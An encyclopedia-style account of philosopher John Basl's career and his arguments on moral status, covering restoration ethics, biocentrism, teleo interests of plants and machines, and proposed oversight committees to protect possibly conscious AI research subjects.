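# John Basl: His Career and His Work on Moral Status and the Ethics of Technology

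## Education, first post and early work in environmental and animal ethics, 2006 to 2013

John Basl is a philosopher who works on which beings matter morally for their own sake, and on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and data. Northeastern University's staff page *John Basl* lists him as an associate professor of philosophy and an associate director of the Northeastern Ethics Institute in Boston. In his main book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), he argues against the view that every living thing deserves moral concern for its own sake. He has also argued that machines about as cognitively sophisticated as mice or dogs may need the kind of protection people give animals. He presented this view to a wider public in Northeastern University's *Does artificial intelligence deserve the same ethical protections we give to animals?* Both interests go back to his writing on environmental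 and animal ethics as a graduate student and in his first job.

According to his 2018 curriculum vitae, Basl earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy at Northeastern in 2006, then a master's (2009) and a doctorate (2011) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where the philosophy department gave him its Berent Enç award for graduate teaching. Bowling Green State University in Ohio hired him as an assistant professor in 2011, and he served on its animal care and use committee. In 2013 he returned to Northeastern, again as an assistant professor.

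Basl had kept his ties to Northeastern throughout these years. He held a $55,000 research fellowship with the university's Nanotechnology and Society Research Group for the summers of 2008 to 2012. The group's researchers included Ronald Sandler, a philosopher of the environment and of new technology who now directs the Ethics Institute. Sandler had also trained in Madison, receiving his doctorate there in 2001, according to Northeastern University's *Ronald Sandler*. Basl gave a talk on "Restoration, Restitution, and Nanotechnology" in the first year of the fellowship, and by 2010 he and Sandler had published a joint commentary on transhumanism and human dignity. Sandler also thanked Basl for comments on his paper about restoring ecosystems, *Global Warming and Virtues of Ecological Restoration*. It is only a guess that the fellowships helped Basl get the job, but when the department hired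 him in 2013, he was a former student who had already written with one of its members.

### Who matters, and in what way

Basl's arguments rely on a few terms that other philosophers use loosely. In his broad sense, something has moral status if it matters in any way in moral deliberation. In *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness* (2013), Basl points out that even a rock has moral status if somebody owns it or if it is part of a work of art. He is concerned with the narrower notion of a moral patient. A being is a moral patient if and only if agents like us must take its interests into account, for its own sake, whenever those interests are at stake.

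To have interests is to have a welfare, which means that things can go better or worse for the being and that others can benefit or harm it. Basl's later paper *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (2014) gives a matching definition of interests as the things that add to a being's welfare when satisfied and reduce it when frustrated.

In the definition, "for its own sake" separates duties owed to a being from duties that concern it but are owed to someone else. A dog walker's duty to look after a dog is owed to the owner who hired the walker. But kicking a dog for no reason would wrong the dog even if nobody owned it. The phrase "agents like us" covers cases where we could not know about a being's welfare. If rocks had a welfare that no human being could ever discover, Basl says, we would either have no duty to them or have a complete excuse for neglecting that duty,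 and for practical purposes they would not be moral patients.

Basl argues that philosophers can work out who counts morally before they settle which general theory of right action is true, such as utilitarianism, on which the right act produces the most good, or a Kantian theory of duties and rights. We already know that sane adult humans are moral patients without knowing which theory is true. Utilitarians also disagree about who counts and how much. Peter Singer treats all sentient beings as equals, while R. G. Frey, also a utilitarian, gives the lives of normal human adults extra value, so utilitarianism alone cannot settle the question. Philosophers who argue that animals matter don't usually appeal to a general theory either. They start from infants and people with severe mental disabilities, who plainly matter, and ask what relevant difference separates them from a chimpanzee.

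This is enough for the debate about animals to proceed. It helps less with a plant or a machine, because there is no agreed case as similar to argue from, and a person's general theory may well determine which comparisons seem relevant. Basl grants that the theory still determines how to treat moral patients, including when it is permissible to sacrifice one.

Sentience is the capacity to enjoy and to suffer. Basl keeps suffering apart from pain: pain is a sensation, and suffering is an aversion to what one feels. Whether sentience is the dividing line between beings that matter for their own sake and everything else is the central dispute in environmental ethics. Kent Dunnington, a philosopher at Biola University, lays out the four standard answers in a review of *The Death of the Ethic of Life*:

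- Anthropocentrism: only human beings matter for their own sake.
- Sentientism: all sentient beings do.
- Biocentrism: all living organisms do, sentient or not.
- Holism: some collections of organisms, usually species and ecosystems, matter as well.

If a mine poisons a lake, an anthropocentrist counts the harm to the people who drink from it. A sentientist adds the harm to the otters, a biocentrist adds the harm to the reeds, and a holist adds the harm to the lake's ecosystem, as something with moral status of its own.

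### Restoration as a debt

All four camps can agree that poisoning the lake was wrong. Basl builds on that agreement in *Restitutive Restoration* (2010), one of his first two refereed articles. He asks what people owe after they have damaged nature, and whether they can meet that obligation by restoring the damaged place.

Philosophers had long been suspicious of restoration. In "Faking Nature" (1982), Robert Elliot compared a restored landscape to a forged sculpture. Even a perfectly rebuilt wetland lacks the value that came from the old one's natural origin, just as a perfect copy of a Bernini lacks the value that comes from Bernini having carved the original. Eric Katz went further in 1992, arguing that restoration is another act of domination over nature because a restored place is an artifact and artifacts serve human purposes. Basl accepts a moderate form of Elliot's point. A restored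 place loses the value of its origin but may gain other value, for instance as a home for a species that has since become rare.

His own argument is more about the people who restore the place than the place itself. Restitution means making things right after doing wrong, and Basl argues that it has two requirements. The first, which he calls reparative, is to repay the victim. A man who once tramples his neighbour Jane's flowers can make things right by buying seeds and helping her replant. The second, which he calls remediative, is to correct the character traits that produced the wrong. It applies when those traits are bad dispositions likely to cause more such wrongs. Suppose the man takes Jane's car out of her garage every month, and each time returns it clean and pays for the petrol. He has repaid her but has not made things right, because the fault lies in how he regards Jane and her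 property.

To show that reform of character differs from prevention, Basl imagines Andy, a committed pacifist whom nobody fears but who often screams at people in shops. A judge sends him to an anger management class. The clerk he shouted at wants nothing from him, so the sentence cannot be repayment. Basl says the class would still be fitting if Andy were about to become a hermit on an island, so its purpose cannot be to protect the public. This is the weakest step in the paper. Many readers may see no point in teaching self-control to a man who will never meet anyone again, and in a note Basl concedes that preventing further wrongs may itself be part of making right. On that reading, reform of character would still belong to restitution, but it would no longer be distinct from prevention.

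In the environmental case, Basl argues that much of the damage done by people in industrial countries comes from overconsumption, which comes from traits such as greed and gluttony. People with those traits therefore have a duty to change themselves. Restoration is a suitable way to do this if it weakens at least some of the traits and does not strengthen others that lead to more damage. Basl thinks that hands-on restoration, open to the public and not left to professionals, could give people practice in valuing something other than consumer goods.

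Katz's charge of domination bears on the second condition, since an activity that teaches domination would make matters worse. Basl replies that Katz confuses two senses of "anthropocentric". Everything people make is anthropocentric in the sense that humans made it, but not all of it expresses the belief that humans rank above the rest of nature. A splint for a bird's broken wing does not, and neither would traps around a wilderness that caught only human intruders and removed them. The reply counters the claim that restoration *must* express domination. Whether restoration in fact makes people better is an empirical question, and Basl admits that there was little data on it.

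The argument has a further gap, because Basl cites mindfulness training as another proposed cure for consumerism. If a meditation course reduces consumerism as well as planting trees does, the debt gives nobody a particular reason to plant trees. The argument supports restoration as one possible means of reform, and Basl presents his argument as a complement to the better-known reasons for restoration.

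In the paper, Basl also worked around the question of who matters, which he had not answered. A pickpocket who has stolen only wallets without identification can never repay his victims, but he can still come to respect other people's property. Similarly, people can mend their own habits without first knowing whether they have wronged humans, otters, reeds or ecosystems. Basl therefore does not have to choose among the four views, but his account leaves out repayment altogether. Later critics have focused on repayment. *Replacement and irreversibility* (2018), written against a different account of restoration as moral repair, argues that the idea of repair loses its meaning in nature because restoration puts new entities in place of the old ones. Most of that objection does not apply to Basl's account, because it does not promise to compensate anyone. But he said that an account of repayment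 would need a particular view of moral status, and in 2010 he did not offer one.

### Animals changed by biotechnology

Basl wrote a chapter on biotechnology and farm animals for the *Oxford Handbook of Animal Ethics* (2011) with Robert Streiffer, a professor of bioethics and philosophy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who is interested in agricultural biotechnology. Arguing about whether genetic engineering is bad for a cow or a hen requires an account of what "bad for" means, and Basl's later papers cite the chapter for its overview of theories of welfare.

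Those theories fall into three families, which Dunnington's review calls mind-only, mind-world and world-only. On a mind-only theory such as hedonism, a being's life goes well if its experiences are good. On a mind-world theory, it goes well if the world matches what the being wants. On world-only theories, which Basl calls objective-list views, some things can be good or bad for a being regardless of what it feels or wants.

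If a hen's genes made it unable to mind a crowded cage, a hedonist would have to say that the cage does not harm it. On an objective-list view, the cage may still harm the hen because the hen cannot walk or spread its wings. Some opponents of genetically modified animals go further and count an animal's integrity or dignity as part of its welfare, so the modification itself could harm it.

Basl leans towards the objective list. In the 2014 paper he compares two men, Sam and Sham, whose lives feel exactly the same to them. Sam's wife is faithful, while Sham's wife deceives him so well that he will never know. Sam seems to have the better life, even if Sham would sincerely say that he does not care. But Basl adds that living without illusion can be good only for a being that can understand what that is. Many items on the list may therefore require some sort of mind, and the hen's freedom to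 spread its wings is a harder case than Sham's marriage.

His work with Streiffer still left open the possibility that if welfare does not always require experience, it may not always require consciousness either, and Basl cites the 2011 chapter for this possibility. Trees and other things without minds might then have a welfare. Basl was already giving talks on the related problem, in the philosophy of biology, of whether natural selection acts on groups of organisms as well as on individuals, and whether a biotic community could matter morally if it does.

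By 2011 researchers had engineered mice with better memory and learning, mice that could see an extra range of colours, and mice that lived up to 65 percent longer. Sandler lists these in *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011), an essay for the National Humanities Center, and asks when such a change alters what people owe the animal. Often it alters only the details. People already owed mice compassion, but if cleverer mice find routine handling stressful, compassion requires gentler handling. A chimpanzee given an adult human's powers of reasoning, however, would gain new rights, including the right to refuse the next experiment. Sandler sees nothing wrong in itself with raising an animal's moral status, but he worries that researchers might not notice they had done so. He concludes that if they cannot put safeguards in place, some of these experiments should not go ahead.

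Basl had raised a similar worry in a 2010 article on human enhancement and public policy, and he devoted a chapter to it, "Sensitivity Enhancement", in *Designer Biology* (2013), which he edited with Sandler. According to the online archive PhilArchive, the volume has thirteen chapters on subjects from sex selection and synthetic biology to geoengineering. Basl thinks mistreatment is more likely in tests of cognitive enhancements on animals than in traditional animal research, because such a test may change what an animal can feel, want or understand, and so change what counts as treating it well. Researchers may have no way to detect the change, and the animal may have no way to communicate it. Researchers who have not been taught to expect it will go on treating the animal as an ordinary member of its species.

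His essay on artificial consciousness from the same year gives an example. Scientists inject human stem cells into the brains of guppies, hoping for a cheap animal model of Parkinson's disease, and plan to keep the fish like ordinary guppies. Basl writes that the research is almost certainly unethical if there is a real chance that the fish will end up with minds much more like ours. The fault lies in planning to give such a creature far less than it is due, not in making it. Scientists who could not discover a subject's interests might have an excuse, but Basl holds that they must first try.

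The argument does not depend on the extreme case. The same mistake already harms an enhanced mouse that suffers more from its cage than its keepers realise, whether or not its moral status has risen. It is harder to answer the objection that ignorance may be the smaller part of the problem. Laboratories used chimpanzees in invasive experiments even though chimpanzees make their preferences fairly plain. Better detection protects an animal only if the people in charge are willing to act on what they find.

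To know what to look for, even willing researchers would need an account of which capacities give a being interests, and Basl had not yet given one. With a mouse or a guppy, they can at least start from what biologists know about the species. By 2013 he was asking the same questions about machines, for which researchers have no such starting point.

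## Whether plants, artifacts and machines matter morally, 2012 to 2019

Basl sorts interests into two kinds. A psychological interest depends on a being's mental capacities, as a dog's interest in escaping a beating does. A teleo interest, his own term, depends on how a thing's parts and processes are organized toward ends, and a thing without a mind can have one. Biocentrists, who hold that every living organism matters morally for its own sake, need teleo interests because most organisms have no mind.

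### How a plant can have interests

People say that acid is bad for a maple and sunlight is good for it. *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* describes two ways that philosophers who tie welfare to consciousness try to explain such remarks away. Peter Singer regards them as incoherent. Joel Feinberg thinks they are really about people, so that acid is bad for the maple only because people like maples. Basl points out that weed killer is useful to gardeners precisely because it is bad for weeds, though he grants that the way people talk is only a starting point. He also distinguishes having an interest in something from taking an interest in it. A smoker who does not care about quitting takes no interest in it, but may still have an interest in quitting.

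A biocentrist must then say what a plant's good consists in, and Basl sets two conditions on the answer. The good must not be arbitrary, so there has to be a fact about what is good for the maple. It must also not be derivative, because if the maple's good were ultimately a human good, any duty to protect the tree would really be a duty to people.

Basl thinks the etiological account of ends is the best way to meet both conditions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only a heart that fails to pump is defective, so pumping must be what the heart is for. The etiological account explains this purpose by the heart's etiology, or causal history. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors survive and breed. The noise was a by-product that did not help. Natural selection has no aims, but on this account a trait has a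 purpose if natural selection explains why it is there.

In the 2019 book, Basl turns this into a definition, which the philosopher Parisa Moosavi quotes in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*. Something is good for a non-sentient organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends. An organism has an end if and only if the population it descends from underwent selection for that end at the level of individual organisms. Maples descend from trees that grew tall and caught the light, so growth is one of a maple's ends and sunlight is good for the tree.

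The definition makes a thing's interests depend on its history. A maple that came together by chance, identical to its neighbour, would have no ends, and drought would not be bad for it. Basl accepts this in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* (2012). He imagines throwing gears over his shoulder that happen to land arranged as a working clock. In his view the result is not a clock, and nobody frustrates its ends by failing to wind it. A dog that popped into existence would still have psychological interests, so it would still be wrong to torture it. It is easier to accept that the chance clock has no ends than that the chance maple has none. Drought would kill that maple in the same way it kills the one next to it, and many people will say that it harms both or neither.

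### From maples to corkscrews

Basl wrote the 2012 paper in reply to the philosopher Sune Holm, who had criticized an earlier version of the theory by the environmental ethicist Gary Varner. On Varner's version, only natural selection can give an organism interests. Holm imagined Arto, an artificial organism designed to sustain itself and reproduce. Varner's version implies that Arto has no interest even in its own membrane continuing to work. Basl agreed that this was wrong, but thought the theory should be widened to include selection by designers, who chose Arto's membrane for its ability to filter. Designers also chose the spiral of a corkscrew for its function, so the wider theory gives corkscrews interests too, which is a problem for biocentrists. Basl accepted this result. He rejected what he called a central dogma of environmental ethics, that organisms have goods of their own to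 which we owe consideration and artifacts do not.

He and Sandler made the case at length in two 2013 papers on synthetic organisms. Because engineers design and build such an organism, it is both a living thing and an artifact, which makes it a test case for any distinction philosophers draw between the two. If only natural selection can give an organism interests, a designed bacterium has none, even if it feeds and divides like any other. If being alive is enough, the biocentrist has to name some feature of life that explains why. Self-regulation doesn't set living things apart, since a computer also speeds up its fan when it gets hot and quarantines infected files.

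In the 2014 paper, Basl calls the result the Comparable Welfare Thesis: if plants and other organisms without sentience have teleo interests, then so do mere machines. He uses "mere machine" for a machine that lacks the capacity for attitudes such as liking or aversion. Because the thesis is only a conditional, someone who thinks that neither plants nor machines have interests can accept it.

The main objection to the thesis is that a machine's ends are ours, not its own. Paul Taylor, who wrote a classic defence of biocentrism, held that a machine's goals are derivative, whereas a living thing's are original. Basl and Sandler find two claims in Taylor's view.

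One claim is that machines exist only because we have a use for them. But the same is true of crops, and a drought would be bad for a field of corn even if the farmer had abandoned it. The other claim is that nobody can explain a machine's ends without mentioning its designer's intentions. Basl replies that dogs have interests of their own, even though what early humans wanted from them partly shaped what they are. Likewise, a promotion benefits someone even if a parent steered them towards that career.

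The dog and the child are weak evidence here because both have minds. An end that somebody else instilled can become their own once they care about it, but a corkscrew cannot care about anything. Corn is a better comparison, though a critic can say that its ends go back to wild grasses that nobody bred. The synthetic organism avoids both objections because it has no mind and its ends can come entirely from a designer. Anyone who thinks that starving a designed bacterium is bad for it needs some other reason to exclude the corkscrew.

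### Whether machines had attitudes

Even if plants and machines have equal teleo interests, a machine could matter more than a plant if it also had psychological interests. In the 2014 paper, Basl asked which mental capacities would give a machine psychological interests. He held that an artificial mind with all our capacities would be our moral equal, whatever it was made of. He thought researchers were more likely to produce something closer to an animal mind, or a mind unlike any we know, so he needed to consider the capacities separately for those cases.

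Basl holds that a sensation would harm a conscious machine only if the machine had some attitude towards it, such as aversion. Showing a red square to a machine that is conscious only of colours, then leaving it in the dark, would not harm it, because it has no feelings about either. The sensation of pain would not harm a machine that did not dislike it, even if the machine remembered it. A dog hit with a sledgehammer has both the sensation and an aversion to it, and the aversion gives the dog a psychological interest. Such basic attitudes are enough, since newborn babies may have little beyond sensations and simple reactions to them, and they are plainly moral patients, beings whose own welfare we must take into account.

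It is less clear whether attitudes are also *necessary*, and Basl changed his mind about this. In the version he presented at a Birmingham congress in 2012, he thought it might be wrong to deceive a machine that had concepts but no attitudes, and he advised treating such a machine as a moral patient to be safe. By 2014 he had dropped this advice. A self-driving car might already have the concept of a stop sign, in the sense that it reliably picks out stop signs. If so, engineers could perhaps give it the concept of authenticity too. Basl found it unnatural to say that such a machine would be worse off if it took itself for a car when it was a simulation of one. He admitted in a note that he might be failing to imagine what it is like to have concepts without attitudes, but he put the burden of proof on those who disagreed.

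He then turned to the machines of the time, including chess computers, missile guidance systems, IBM's question-answering computer Watson and Apple's voice assistant Siri. We believe that other people have minds because they share our ancestry, have bodies like ours and behave as we do, and we reason the same way about animals. A computer shares no ancestry with us and is physically completely different, so only its behaviour could be evidence of a mind, and behaviour is poor evidence when a programmer has arranged it. Siri could say that it disliked something, but only because somebody had written the line. Basl concluded that there was no evidence that these machines were conscious, let alone that they had attitudes.

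Basl did not claim to have evidence that computers lacked attitudes. He left that question to experts on the brain, and remarked that by the same standard we should be agnostic about toasters and corkscrews. But he argued that agnosticism made no practical difference. Even if a computer had attitudes, nobody could tell whether it enjoyed running its programs or hated it, so nobody could act on its interests.

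This step relies on a distinction between a permissible act and an excused one. An act is permissible if there is no obligation not to do it, whatever the agent knows. An agent may have an excuse for an impermissible act if she could not have known better. Basl imagines a world in which utilitarianism is true and a woman buys a car after weighing the consequences as well as she can. On a trip to Washington she hits and kills the President, who has run into the road, and a series of wars follows. Buying the car was impermissible, because not buying it would have had far better results, but nobody should hold her responsible. In the same way, we may have obligations to our computers and an excuse for failing to meet them.

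In 2012 Basl had relied on the principle that "ought" implies "can", by which we have no obligation to consider a machine's interests if we cannot find out what they are. He kept this argument in a note in 2014 for readers who think that obligations depend on what we can know. The argument from excuse, by contrast, allows that people may be wronging machines all the time without being to blame. It also applies only while we are ignorant, so Basl says we should treat current machines as mere machines only until we can tell whether they are conscious, or until we have good reason to think we may be creating consciousness and some idea of what attitudes it has.

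Basl thought that a rule against making anything we cannot know how to treat well would be too restrictive as long as there was no good reason to believe that anyone was building the functional basis of consciousness.

### A million trees

Machines might still matter because of their teleo interests. Basl gives two reasons for ignoring these interests in practice. First, people mostly use machines for their intended purposes, so the machine's interests and ours usually coincide, although a driver who brakes too hard wears out the brakes. Second, when they conflict, our legitimate psychological interests always outweigh teleo interests. For example, a person who does not want children does nothing wrong by choosing sterilization, even though it frustrates the teleo interests of a working reproductive system.

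That case involves only a few teleo interests, weighed against a strong wish, so Basl adds one that involves many more. In it, biologists could learn something important about the origins of plant life by growing a million trees and then destroying them. Assuming no harmful side effects, he thinks the experiment is permissible, even though it frustrates an enormous number of teleo interests to satisfy our curiosity. If so, he writes, "You may recycle your computers with impunity," because the same reasoning applies to machines.

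Basl considers the case of someone destroying a million computers for no reason. He answers that few people want to do this, and that in practice it would be wrong on so many other grounds that the machines' interests would not affect the verdict. He also considers conflicts in which only teleo interests are at stake, such as those between a parasitic plant and its host, or in a chess computer playing against itself. He says these raise no moral question unless an agent has to make a decision, in which case somebody's psychological interests are usually involved too.

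A biocentrist may deny that the experiment on the trees is permissible and accuse Basl of assuming what he set out to prove. Basl more or less concedes this: "There is no thought experiment that will not beg the question." He takes it as obvious that research which destroys machines is acceptable even for modest gains, and he offers no further argument to those who disagree.

This is candid, but it means the case will persuade only people who already think trees count for little. It also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Basl draws. Even if important knowledge outweighs the interests of a million trees, each tree's interests could still have a little weight. A biocentrist who gave every tree a tiny weight could approve the experiment and still object to destroying a billion trees on a whim. To refute that biocentrist, Basl needed an argument that teleo interests carry no moral weight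 at all.

### Hives, species and ecosystems

Most biocentrists hold that an individual maple matters morally but a forest does not. They say that a maple has ends, while an ecosystem is only a collection of things that have ends, and they usually give natural selection as the reason. Basl argues in *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism* (2017) that natural selection does not support this distinction.

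The etiological account was originally a theory about parts, such as hearts. A biocentrist needs the whole organism to have ends, and it is not enough that its parts have purposes. If it were, the endocrine system would have a welfare too. The natural answer is that selection acts on organisms, since hearts spread because they helped whole animals survive, but this works only if organisms are the *sole* units on which selection acts. Biologists and philosophers hold three main views about what selection acts on, and Basl argues that none of them gives the biocentrist what is needed.

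- **Conventionalism** says that there is no fact of the matter, and that biologists may describe selection at whatever level is convenient. Then whether a maple has ends depends on what biologists find useful, which breaks both of Basl's conditions.
- **Multi-level realism** says that selection really does act at several levels. Imagine animals that pair for life, some of which share their food and some of which do not. Within a mixed pair the selfish partner does better, so selection among individuals favours selfishness. But if pairs of sharers raise the most young, selection among pairs favours sharing. Pairs and larger groups could then have ends as well.
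- **Reductionism** says that selection really happens at a low level. On Richard Dawkins's version the units are genes, and organisms are vehicles that genes use to copy themselves. That leaves the organism out. If the biocentrist brings it back in as a vehicle, groups can be vehicles too. George C. Williams argued instead that explanations in terms of individuals are simpler. Basl replies that where groups do vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, group selection adds nothing extravagant to the explanation.

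A biocentrist could still assume that group selection never happens, but Basl thinks the evidence is against that assumption. He expects that whole species and ecosystems will rarely or never qualify as units of selection, while beehives, ant colonies and close symbiotic partnerships may. On this theory, a hive would therefore have a welfare but a rainforest would not, which neither biocentrists nor holists want. This difficulty would remain even if someone found a good reason to exclude artifacts.

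### The dilemma of 2019

*The Death of the Ethic of Life* brings these arguments together. In a review, Dunnington praises the book's fairness, since Basl spends the first half building the best version of biocentrism he can. In the second half, he argues that this version faces a dilemma. If biocentrists reject the etiological account, they lose the only good explanation of how a plant can have a welfare. If they accept it, then corkscrews, computers and some groups of organisms also have a welfare and, by biocentrists' own reasoning, matter morally for their own sake.

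Saying that only natural selection can give things ends does not help biocentrists. As Dunnington explains, they would then have to hold that if God had designed plants for certain purposes, the plants would have no ends. That seems backwards, since deliberate design is the clearest source of purpose.

Basl accepts that plants and corkscrews both have a welfare, but denies that having one is enough to matter morally. He argues for this with a variant of the thought experiment about the last man on Earth. The last woman on Earth is about to die and wonders whether to shut down or destroy her remaining artifacts. Basl expects readers to agree that she has no obligation to spare them. If an artifact's welfare gives her no obligation, and a plant's welfare is of the same kind, then a plant's welfare gives her none either. This is a better argument than the one about the million trees, because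 there is nothing important to weigh against the artifacts' welfare.

Moosavi objects that the thought experiment has two possible explanations. Artifacts may have interests that do not matter, as Basl says, or they may have no interests. She thinks he needs to explain why their interests would not matter, and that without an explanation the simpler conclusion is that they have none. If she is right, the case of the last woman shows nothing about plants unless Basl has already established that plants and artifacts are alike.

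The book argues indirectly against holism, the view that some collections matter for their own sake. On the etiological account, species and ecosystems have no ends, so they have no welfare on which to base a claim to moral status. This argument does not apply to holists who value a species for its rarity or beauty, because their view does not depend on its welfare.

### Replies on behalf of biocentrism

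According to Dunnington, Basl ends the book by listing four ways in which a biocentrist could still respond:

1. Deny that the best form of biocentrism gives non-sentient beings this kind of moral standing.
2. Explain their welfare by something other than ends.
3. Explain their ends by something other than selection.
4. Find a new reason to separate individual organisms from artifacts and collectives.

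Dunnington adds two more replies. A biocentrist could base a plant's moral status on something other than its welfare. Or a religious biocentrist could say that only things God selected for a purpose have a welfare, which would include maples but not corkscrews. Only theists can give the second reply, and they would have to explain why God's purposes give a thing a welfare when an engineer's do not.

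Holm (2017) had already explored the third of Basl's four routes in *Teleology and biocentrism*, which appeared in an issue of *Synthese* that Holm and Basl edited together. Holm challenges Basl and Sandler's reliance on selection and considers a theory based on how organisms maintain themselves. On this theory, a heart is for pumping because pumping keeps the body alive, and the body in turn keeps the heart alive. The theory excludes corkscrews because they don't maintain themselves in this way. But Basl had pointed out in 2012 that candle flames and hurricanes also sustain themselves, so the theory includes other unwanted cases.

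Moosavi gives the fullest reply, although she addresses only whether plants can have interests, not whether they matter morally. She attacks both steps in Basl's argument, from selection to ends and from ends to interests. She challenges the first step with two examples from the philosopher Mark Bedau. In one, a stick floating down a river lodges against a rock, and the backwash it creates holds it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays, but the stick is not there to make backwash. Basl and Sandler had an answer to cases like this in 2013. They held that what matters is why a thing came to exist, and the backwash explains only why the stick remains. Bedau's other example is harder for them to answer. Some clay crystals copy themselves with variations and meet the conditions for natural selection, yet hardly anyone thinks they have ends.

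Against the second step, Moosavi asks who benefits when something achieves its end. Eyes are for seeing, but seeing benefits the person, not the eyes. Basl can reply that this is why his definition refers to selection at the level of the whole organism. But a kitchen knife's clean cut seems to benefit the cook. Taylor's distinction between original and derivative ends was an attempt to capture this, and Moosavi thinks any successful argument for plant interests has to make sense of it.

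In her view, Basl goes wrong by trying to derive a claim about what is *good* for a plant from purely descriptive facts about its ancestors. She proposes an account of function that does not reduce to such facts, and argues that it would exclude artifacts. She acknowledges that this version of the argument has a more limited reach. A sentientist who doubts that anything can be good for a maple will want to know why they should accept an account of function that does not start from neutral facts. Basl turned to natural selection to answer such skeptics.

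## A proposal for ethical review of AI research, and the question of AI rights, 2016 to 2026

In 2014 Basl concluded that people could ignore whatever interests the computers of the time might have, but he was stricter about machines that researchers might build later. In his 2013 essay on artificial consciousness, he defends a presumption against research that aims to create conscious machines with capacities like those of mammals, birds or humans. He does not think making such a being is wrong in itself, any more than breeding dogs or having children is. He thinks it becomes wrong when there is a serious risk both that the machine will be a moral patient and that people will mistreat it.

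Basl thinks the risk of mistreatment is easy to see, because nobody oversees this research on behalf of its subjects and nobody teaches researchers what to look out for. Researchers may also fail to notice that they have created a conscious program. He imagines programs that copy themselves with small errors and multiply according to how well they solve a series of problems chosen to encourage consciousness to evolve. If it did evolve, the researchers would not immediately know. They also would not know what was good for the programs, since different moral patients can need different care, as chimpanzees and dogs do.

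The chance of creating a moral patient is much harder to estimate, since nobody knows what consciousness requires. Basl proposes that we assume it is fairly high until we have reason to think otherwise, because researchers choose the methods they consider most likely to work. This is weak evidence, since alchemists also chose the methods they considered most promising, and they failed. Basl grants that the assumption is "perhaps" artificial, and it works better as a rule about who has the burden of proof. But the rule only covers people who are trying to create consciousness, so it would miss a company that produced a conscious system by accident while building a better assistant.

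Researchers can override the presumption in three ways. They can show that their project is very unlikely to produce a moral patient. They can study what is good and bad for the beings they create, which makes mistreatment less likely. Or they can show that the research is so valuable that it is worth doing however badly the machines fare. Utilitarians will accept this last reason more readily than Kantians.

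Somebody has to decide whether a project meets one of these conditions, and Basl had seen one way of doing this when he served on Bowling Green's animal care and use committee. In 2016 he and Sandler proposed similar committees for AI. Their talk at a Columbia University workshop in March was titled "Do we need AI research subjects oversight committees?", according to the programme in the Italian Academy's *Robotics* (2016). By October, at a conference on the ethics of AI at New York University, the title had become "The Case for AI Research Subjects Oversight Committees".

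In the abstract that NYU (2016) printed for the October talk, Basl and Sandler say the committees' main aim is to ensure that people treat the AIs they create in a way that fits the AIs' moral status. They think this will be hard because nobody knows what form advanced AI will take, whether we will be able to tell when it has arrived, or what treatment would suit it. They ask who should sit on a committee, what guidance its members should have, and what powers they need to protect research subjects without stopping the field from advancing.

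Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and Mara Garza gave a talk in the same session. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) had already pointed readers to Basl's work on AI below the human level. In their talk, they proposed two principles, that designers should make AIs that provoke reactions suited to their real moral status and that they should avoid making AIs whose moral status is unclear. If everyone followed the second principle, a committee would have few hard cases to review, but Basl and Sandler were planning for a world in which people build AIs of unclear moral status anyway.

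### The mouse before the android

Basl and Schwitzgebel then wrote an essay for the online magazine *Aeon*, which published it in 2019 as "AIs should have the same ethical protections as animals". Several sites reprinted it, including Big Think. The Next Web's headline for its reprint, *Here's why AI deserves the same rights as animals* (2019), goes further than they do. They discuss protection in research and say only that some future AI might deserve it.

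Basl and Schwitzgebel think that researchers will probably create an AI about as cognitively sophisticated as a mouse or a dog before they create anything like the characters that discussions of robot rights usually concern, such as Data, the android in *Star Trek*, or Dolores, a robot in the series *Westworld*. Unlike Data, an AI with a mouse's mind could not complain about mistreatment and start an argument about its rights, so people might hurt it without ever learning that they had.

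Basl and Schwitzgebel agree that an AI deserves this kind of protection only if it is conscious, with real joy and suffering. Whether conscious AI is close depends on which theory of consciousness is true. On what they call liberal theories, consciousness needs only the right sort of information processing. A conscious system might, for example, have a flexible model of itself among the objects around it, direct its attention and plan far ahead. They thought researchers might already be on the verge of building such a system. On conservative theories, consciousness may need particular biological features, such as a brain that resembles a mammal's in its fine structure, in which case artificial consciousness is far off. Basl and Schwitzgebel do not choose between these theories, but they argue that if we cannot rule out the liberal ones, we should prepare for the possibility that they are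 true.

They model their proposal on the animal care and use committee. Scientists who want to experiment on vertebrates submit their plans to the committee, which checks that the work will not kill animals needlessly or make them suffer unduly. The standards are stricter for experiments involving human stem cells, and especially human brain cells. The authors write that AI research carried some of the same ethical risks, but nobody reviewed it for them.

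The proposed committees would include AI designers, consciousness scientists, ethicists and interested members of the community. They would identify the ethical risks of new kinds of AI and weigh them against the benefits of the research. Basl and Schwitzgebel expected them to approve everything that researchers were doing in 2019, because on most mainstream theories no existing AI had experiences that called for moral concern. They wanted the committees in place early because societies had usually protected research subjects only after scandals such as needless vivisection, the Nazi medical crimes and the Tuskegee study of syphilis. In an interview with Northeastern University that May, Basl described the "nightmare scenario" as creating a conscious machine and causing it pain without knowing it.

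Some coverage focused on the essay's historical examples. BioEdge's *Robots could attain an animal level of consciousness* said the philosophers feared we were following in the footsteps of Nazi doctors. They had mentioned those doctors to show that rules tend to come late, and had not compared AI researchers to them. Futurism's *Are we close to building AI that resembles conscious entities?* was closer to the essay's tone. It said that kicking a robot vacuum cleaner hurts nobody, but agreed that it may make sense to be ready.

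The proposed protection is also modest. An animal care committee lets scientists kill mice if the purpose is good enough. An AI with the same protection would have somebody to speak for its interests before an experiment, but no right to refuse.

### Whether a committee could do the work

In 2014 Basl held that we have an excuse for harming machines when we cannot detect their interests, which may seem to make the proposed committee unnecessary. Part of the answer is that the excuse covers only what people could not have found out, and a committee could make sure that researchers try to find out. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* Basl warned that as artificial consciousness gets closer, carelessness about these questions could lead us to torture beings that deserve respect.

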